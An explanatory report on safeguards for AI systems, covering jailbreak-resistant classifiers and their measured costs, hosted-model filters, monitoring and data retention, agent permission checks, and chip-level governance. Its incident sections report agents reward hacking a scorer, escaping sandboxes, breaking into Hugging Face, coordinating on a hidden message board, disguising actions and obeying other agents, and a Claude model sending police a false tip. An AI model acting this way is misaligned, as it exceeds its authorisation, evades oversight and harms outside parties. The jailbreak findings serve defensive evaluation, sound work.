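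The clearest result is the saving in computing. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on the discovery of a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts were independent, they would have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The systems also guarded different models, and the target questions changed partway through.

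Anthropic compares the new filter's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but when the team rebuilt the older design for these tests, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month of trial use in which the new filter ran alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The results also depend on who the attackers are. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

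### How long skilled testers need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The institute has still found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

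Getting past the safeguards takes hours only where the developer has concentrated its defences. For one model, testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, including separate classifiers around the model, so there is little reason to expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable.

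More recent results are mixed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, participants in its outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attack costs instead of how long it takes. Its team broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. The team counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini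 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Yet the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. FAR.AI assumes in its prices that the attacker puts in little effort, and warns that expertise can increase the number of successful jailbreaks tenfold on some models. A good leaderboard score therefore means that cheap, recycled attacks fail.

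Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect an attacker before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker who fails for seven hours leaves a record of flagged requests on the provider's servers.

### Filters and vetted access in Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes the same two-stage design in a current product, Fable 5.1. For cybersecurity, a probe screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic, and a separate model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks by agents, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

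On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. The filters triggered so consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A false alarm does less harm under this arrangement, because the user still gets an answer from the weaker model. But an attacker also gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is easier to jailbreak. The news site SC Media reported an internal test of Fable 5 in which an automated attacker succeeded at simple hacking tasks 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. The arrangement's safety therefore depends partly on the weaker model being less dangerous.

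Some of the filter's rules use the type of material as a clue to the user's purpose. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have the source code, while attackers often don't.

Other cases can't be separated this way. A penetration tester, hired to break into a company's systems, does much the same work as a criminal hacker. Anthropic writes that the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation, so Fable 5 blocks such requests until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. Narayanan and Kapoor described the same problem for trained refusals, and a better classifier wouldn't solve it because the missing information isn't in the text.

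Identity checks supply some of that information. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards for vetted researchers, and a similar programme covers cybersecurity. A provider can also adjust these permissions separately. Anthropic planned for its first biologists' programme to remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep those for hacking. But vetting doesn't help if someone steals a vetted user's login, and Anthropic has seen attempted misuse through stolen business credentials.

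### Correcting a check after release

The main advantage of server-side filters and monitoring is that the provider can change them after release. OpenAI could likewise withdraw its update to the hosted GPT-4o, but it could not have recalled the open-weight gpt-oss.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it on 12 June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic suspended access, added a new classifier and restored the model worldwide on 1 July, after the government had lifted its restrictions, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

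A provider can also release a model with a crude filter and refine the filter later. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, producing new training data and retraining the classifier, which led to the August update. Anthropic says waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

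Central control also lets a provider change a model's answers without telling the user. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that silently degraded its help with some AI development work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but reversed the policy after an outcry from researchers. The Fable 5 system card now describes switching to an Opus model instead. Researchers could object because Anthropic had disclosed the practice. Outsiders would have found it much harder to tell from the answers alone which filter was running.

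### Monitoring and promises not to keep data

Log review conflicts with zero data retention, which many business customers rely on. Under this arrangement, a provider agrees not to store what customers send or receive, with some exceptions. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all traffic to its most capable models. The change affected organisations with zero-retention arrangements, since Anthropic already kept data from its consumer plans.

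Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why a monitoring system needs records of earlier conversations, instead of checking each one and then discarding it. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, and the system needs those records to connect them. Customers generally accepted this reasoning, but banks, healthcare companies and others in regulated industries have strict rules about who may see their data.

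The compromise that Anthropic announced in September 2026 separates storage from analysis. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Flags go to the customer, whose staff review them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a system with a similar aim, Private Safety Processing, in August.

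This seems well suited to a bank that worries about a stolen login or an agent out of control, because the bank would want the warning. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, since the warning then goes to the people responsible. There is also a gap until the new system is ready, because Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for that period, even though it had described stored data as necessary for effective detection. Some record may remain, because Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero-retention agreements, though not normally the conversations.

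### The burden on legitimate work

Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but that is an average over all users, and a few professions are affected much more heavily.

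*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the overall index of the evaluation company Vals AI when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable refused, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures reduced the score from 93% to 56%. Someone who used the model for office work would barely have noticed the filters, but a chemist might have found it close to useless without Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

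The August update helped with everyday health questions and clinical work, but Fable 5 continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. The company gave the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks questions about isolating toxins would hinder such work.

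A refusal can also delay the response to a security emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, according to Cisco Talos, a security research group. The model refused, so the team had to switch to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and this delayed its response. Talos argues that such safeguards slow down defenders while attackers choose models that don't refuse. It recommends that organisations keep a less restricted model under their own control as a fallback.

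This objection is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because blocking them on a hosted model slows defenders and does little to stop attackers. It is weaker for abilities that only the leading hosted models have. Anthropic partly follows this distinction in its rules. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and treats the search for easier flaws as low-risk. But the safety margin still blocks many low-risk requests.

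### Distillation

Filters on a server check only the traffic that passes through it, and distillation can transfer some of a hosted model's abilities to a model that runs elsewhere. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many requests and trains another model on them. The requests can be ordinary coding or mathematics problems, so a classifier for weapons-related content has nothing to flag. The filters can still withhold prohibited answers, but the new model may gain general skill in reasoning and programming. Its owner can then run it, or publish its weights, without the original provider's filters.

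In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers use it widely, and it isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

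Fable 5 also has a classifier for distillation attempts. When it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a developer trying to copy Fable 5 gets a weaker model's answers. But a request for a worked mathematics solution looks the same whether it comes from a student or a rival company, so detection depends heavily on patterns across requests and accounts, and therefore on logs that some customers don't want providers to keep.

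Open-weight models can also catch up without distillation. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pace continues, filters on a hosted model can keep a new hacking ability from determined attackers for several months, giving vetted defenders time to use it to find and repair flaws.

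## What can applications, operating systems and agent software enforce?

Checks on the user's side can use information that a provider's filters lack, such as the user's age or which folder an agent is about to delete. However, users can often change or replace the software that runs these checks.

### Filters in one application

The 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, included an image filter in code that users ran themselves and could switch off. Casper and colleagues think such filters can be very valuable alongside open-weight models, but call them trivial for users to disable. They suit people who want filtering, such as a school trying to keep its image tool from producing nudity.

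xAI's chatbot, Grok, is available on the social network X and through its own app and website. In January 2026 it drew widespread condemnation for producing images of real women and children undressed. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

The first limit came on 9 January, when Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The standalone app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot found that even on X the limit applied only to public replies to the Grok account. On 14 January X announced a second set of limits. Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times that the announcement did not mention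 the standalone site.

| Way of reaching the image tools | From 9 January | From 14 January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public replies to Grok on X | Paying users only | No editing of real people into revealing clothes, and no generating such images where they are illegal |
| Grok elsewhere on X | Editing still free | No generating such images where they are illegal |
| Grok's own app and website | No change | No limits announced |

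The new limits were also unreliable at first. Matthews reported that staff at The Verge could still edit images this way on 15 January, and that a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics could make photorealistic nudes on Grok's website that Grok on X would not produce.

A limit in one client therefore doesn't apply to the others, even when the same company runs them all. xAI could have applied one rule on its servers, which handle requests from every client. X later let people block Grok from editing photos they upload to X, but that setting can't stop someone from saving a photo and editing it with another tool.

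### Scanning on the device

An operating system can apply a check across many applications. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, with known images of child sexual abuse. Other companies already ran similar checks on their servers, but Apple planned to run its check on the phone.

The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo, a short code designed to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the picture. It would compare this code with the fingerprints of images child-protection organisations had already identified. Encryption would hide the result from both the phone's owner and Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff could then view reduced copies of the matching photos and report the account. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion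 per year.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Harold Abelson and 13 other computer security researchers argued against such systems. Their main objection was that scanning on a device puts a surveillance tool within reach of everything a person keeps there. Apple intended to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but that limit was a policy choice, and a software update could extend the scan to other files. The owner also couldn't read the list of fingerprints, so a government could demand additions without the owner knowing. Apple said it would refuse such demands and use only fingerprints that organisations in at least two countries had supplied. Abelson and colleagues did not think a company's promise was enough of a safeguard, because governments can change the law.

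They also doubted that the scanner would catch determined offenders. Every phone would have a copy, which an attacker could study to learn how to alter an illegal image until it no longer matched, or how to make a harmless image that did. Within weeks of the announcement, outside researchers had extracted a version of the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. That check would reduce the danger to innocent users, but it would not catch illegal images that had been altered to avoid a match.

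Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, the company gave reasons close to those of its critics: scanning private data would create new openings for thieves, and searching for one kind of content could lead to searches for others.

A phone scanning for AI-generated material would need a classifier, because a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on any list. Classifiers make more mistakes than matching against known images does. The objection about extending the search would still apply, since changing what a classifier detects also takes only an update.

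### Passing on the user's age

California's AB 1043, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, has the operating system tell applications the user's age range instead of searching for content. As signed, it takes effect in January 2027. The operating system must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device, and it then reports one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. Developers must request this information when a user downloads and opens their app.

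A chatbot provider could use the signal to apply stricter filters to a 14-year-old, whose age the model would otherwise have to guess from the conversation. Under the law, a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age group on every version of its service. It could not restrict a child in its phone app and then claim not to know the same child's age group on its website, the kind of gap Grok's limits left open.

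Platforms and app makers disagreed over who should check users' ages. Meta and other app makers wanted the app stores to do it once for every app, and Utah and Texas passed laws of this kind in 2025. Apple and Google objected that they would have to collect sensitive information from millions of people, including those who only wanted apps with no age limit. Google also accused Meta of shifting its own responsibility onto the stores.

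Under AB 1043, the platform collects the user's age, and the app maker decides what that age means for its product and is liable if it ignores the age signal. Google, Meta and OpenAI supported the bill. Streaming services and game developers complained that it didn't suit accounts that family members share, and Newsom asked the legislature to deal with this before the law took effect.

Because the law avoids identity checks, the age signal is only as reliable as the answer someone gave when setting up the device. If a parent lends a child an unlocked tablet, it still signals that the user is an adult. Someone who runs a downloaded model on an open-source operating system can change both the signal and the program that receives it. The law seems better suited to ordinary families than to a teenager determined to get around it.

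### Asking the user before an agent acts

Safety checks on an agent apply to its actions, such as deleting a file or sending data to a website. Checking actions is easier in one respect than judging text, because software can stop an action before it has any effect. Agent software usually has permission rules that allow or forbid some kinds of action in advance, and it asks the user about the rest.

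A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system, or a separate virtual computer, blocks the agent's access to outside files and networks. This protection doesn't depend on anyone understanding the agent's plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Each new ability needs configuring, and a task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

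Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally relied on approval prompts by default. Users accepted 93% of them according to that post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to object when asked about a whole task instead of one command.

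An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because none of their own projects were at stake, but they knew that someone was evaluating them.

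Many users had also removed the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let commands run without asking, and these rules were often broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These figures suggest that tiresome prompts give users a reason to disable them.

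### Automatic approval

In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of these decisions. Claude Code first applies fixed rules that let the agent read and search files without further checks and edit files inside the project, where programmers can normally review and undo changes. Other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier before they run.

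The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. This partly answers the objection in *Ring-0 by Default* that a model used as a monitor still reads text the agent controls. But if the agent cancels job 123, for example, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

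A fast, cautious first stage flags actions, and a slower second stage rechecks them, as in Anthropic's chatbot filters. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and simulated attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| Error | Number of test actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
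| Blocks an ordinary action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allows an action beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allows simulated data theft | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change and the agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history, the classifier might treat the request as permission for that much more drastic step.

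The Next Web instead favours a small policy engine outside the model that compares each action with a written policy and a narrow set of permissions for the task. Such an engine could come closer to a reference monitor than any classifier could, because people could inspect all of it. But someone has to write down the permissions, and a request to "clean up" doesn't specify them. Fixed rules work best for things an agent should never do. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside. A user who still wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

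Careful human review may still be better than the classifier, and Anthropic continues to recommend it for high-stakes changes. The August results compare the classifier with what people usually do. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that it allowed.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and part of that test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models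 succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models provided most of the resistance in that test and the classifier added very little. An outside check made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. The check acts on the user's computer, but Anthropic supplies the judgement, and organisations can decide whether the check applies to their staff by fixing a mode for them or turning auto mode off.

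### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. They ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests never took part.

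Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed it would check how they had obtained an answer, but it didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

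Training did not reliably keep the agents within their task. Some wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. One stopped for this reason, then resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Like the classifier in Anthropic's tests, it accepted apparent permission without verifying it. Training did have some effect, since other agents refused to join and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

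The sandbox also failed to confine the agents. OpenAI had tested it, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared service that they could reach from inside the sandbox. That service had its own internet connection, so confinement effectively depended on its security too. From 13 to 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

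OpenAI ran the tests without the system messages, safety classifiers and automatic reviewer of actions that it uses for customers. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, but did not use them in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring for this sort of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the older monitors would have performed.

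People also missed warnings. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI cleared the board while repairing the affected service, but after it restarted the tests, the agents built another board.

The records were not fully safe from the agents either, and a log is weaker evidence if the agent under investigation can alter it. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained instances of agents disguising what they were doing, all on a small scale. Its counts are approximate because it had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls often unreliable.

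OpenAI responded by changing how it confines, monitors and trains its models. It is isolating risky work more strictly, so that compromising one service should not be enough to reach the internet. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New training rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

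### Anthropic's incidents and its October review

Anthropic had similar failures that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in a contractor's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In a fourth, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Both organisations were running the models without cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

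A properly closed network would have prevented the first three incidents. The fourth had no such barrier, so the model's behavior mattered more. Anthropic later found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic briefly halted its internal cybersecurity tests and added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

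In October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and regards their real-world impact as minimal.

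A list of forbidden actions can leave out a harmful one. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a false tip about having seen someone near the scene. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A better-trained model might have recognised that inventing evidence was wrong without a rule against it, but blocking all form submissions would have stopped the tip whatever the model's training.

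The tip was marked as spam and went no further, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, Anthropic can learn less from those tests about how Claude behaves on real websites, which customers' agents still use.

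## What can chips and firmware measure, prove and block?

Permission rules and sandboxes are software, so whoever controls a computer can usually replace them. Chips are harder to change because editing a finished chip's circuits takes specialised laboratory equipment, and secure chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

### Signed firmware and attestation

These protections rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one.

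NVIDIA fuses a private key into each Blackwell AI chip at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the rest of the computer.

When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, a process called secure boot. The hardware then prevents changes to the firmware until the next restart (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). If the chip checked only signatures, an owner could still reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw. The usual remedy is rollback protection, in which the device stores a version number in protected memory and rejects firmware whose number is too low (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

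In remote attestation, the chip signs a report on its identity and configuration, and the computer's main processor adds measurements of the trusted execution environment it has started. This is an isolated area where the work will run, and the machine's operator should be unable to read or change its code and data. A verification service compares the report and measurements with the values expected of an unaltered system. If they match, a customer can send the machine secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it is evidence of which software the machine loaded but not of what that software did afterwards.

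NVIDIA sells this combination as confidential computing. It suits customers who want to rent machines without trusting the company that owns them. In chip governance, the party under suspicion may own the machine and keep it in a locked building, so sophisticated physical attacks matter much more, and NVIDIA's design doesn't cover them. An owner can also run work outside the protected environment. Petrie and Aarne point out that attested software can support a claim about how someone used a chip, but can't stop them from using it differently.

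### From one chip to a rack

Training a large model takes many chips working together, and confidential computing can protect groups of them. Reports on chip governance often say it can't, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeated this in April 2026, when it was already out of date. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100, has a mode that protects eight chips together but leaves the fast links between them unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell systems can protect up to eight chips and encrypt the links as well. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, encrypts every connection inside it, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

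A rack of 72 chips is still tiny compared with a frontier training cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of more than 100,000 H100s, and 100,000 chips would fill nearly 1,400 such racks. According to NVIDIA, the network cards that connect the new racks can encrypt traffic and attest to their own state, so some of the parts of a larger protected system exist.

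The protection reduces speed somewhat. When NVIDIA ran the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on a Blackwell system, confidential computing reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Those tests didn't cover training. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same performance as without encryption for the full Vera Rubin rack.

### Counting operations

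The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Regulators depend on developers to report this number, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check it. A counter in the chip could provide such a check.

H100s already count their operations and track memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a dishonest operator, because designers built them for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them. NVIDIA disables them in its full confidential computing mode because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. A regulator therefore can't get both strong privacy and an operation count from the standard features.

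It is also hard to work out how many operations went into a particular model. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about six days, and each chip's counter would show only a ten-thousandth of the total.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted processor beside each chip attach a receipt to every intermediate result the chip passes on, recording the operations that produced it. Tracing the receipts back to the random weights at the start of training would give the total number of operations used to train the model.

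The receipts must not count the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 100 operations to produce a result and sends it to two others, which each perform 50 more. Each of their receipts shows 150. If a fourth chip combines their outputs and adds the receipts, it gets 300, although the three chips performed only 200 operations. To prevent this, receipts have to record where each part of the work came from. Petrie and colleagues list how to do this efficiently as an open question.

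Even a correct count of training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Ansari cites ways a developer can stay under a threshold without tampering with the counter: fine-tuning a model that someone else trained, distilling a larger one, or having the model use more compute when it answers.

### Limiting how chips connect

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so regulators could restrict the connections instead of counting operations. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which chips communicate at full speed only within an authorised group. A related proposal, from a US government request for comment, would limit communication outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with about 900 gigabytes per second over an H100's fast links.

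Encryption could enforce the limit, because only chips in the group would have the key to read each other's data. Petrie and colleagues estimated how much computation this would take on a chip without dedicated encryption circuits. At about 60 operations per byte, encrypting 900 billion bytes a second takes 54 trillion operations a second, or roughly 3% of an H100's capacity. Blackwell's encrypted links suggest that encrypting data between chips is practical, although NVIDIA built them for privacy and not to cap cluster size.

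Faster chips make a limit on group size less useful. According to NVIDIA's specifications, one Vera Rubin rack can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ low-precision training operations per second, so at peak speed it would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 46 days. Actual training is well below peak speed, but a single rack could still reach that total within months. Regulators would have to shrink the authorised group with each generation of chips or accept larger training runs.

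Newer training methods also need less communication. Ansari reports that startups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, though these models are small by frontier standards. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit on communication speed would prevent frontier training and still permit large scientific computations.

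### Licences that expire

A government might want to disable stolen or smuggled chips, but their new owner can block an "off" signal by keeping the chips off the internet and shielding them from radio. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researcher, proposes adding such licences through a firmware update. Existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. Ansari describes RAND's version, in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A cluster of 10,000 expired chips would do the work of about 100 licensed chips, far too few to train a frontier model but perhaps enough to run some existing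 models.

The licence can arrive by any route, including a storage device that someone carries into the building. If chips need a new licence every three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months, but very frequent renewals would burden honest operators. The chip also needs a way to measure time. Petrie and colleagues note that if it counts its own operating cycles instead of using a clock, an operator could leave it idle and save up usage for later.

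### Off-switches spread across the chip

A licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data left or right.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature using a public key wired permanently into its circuits, then increases its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the block shuts off the part of the chip it controls. A licence can't be reused because each request contains a new random number.

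The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Space on the chip is therefore not much of an obstacle, but designers would still have to arrange the blocks so that no useful path through the chip bypasses them.

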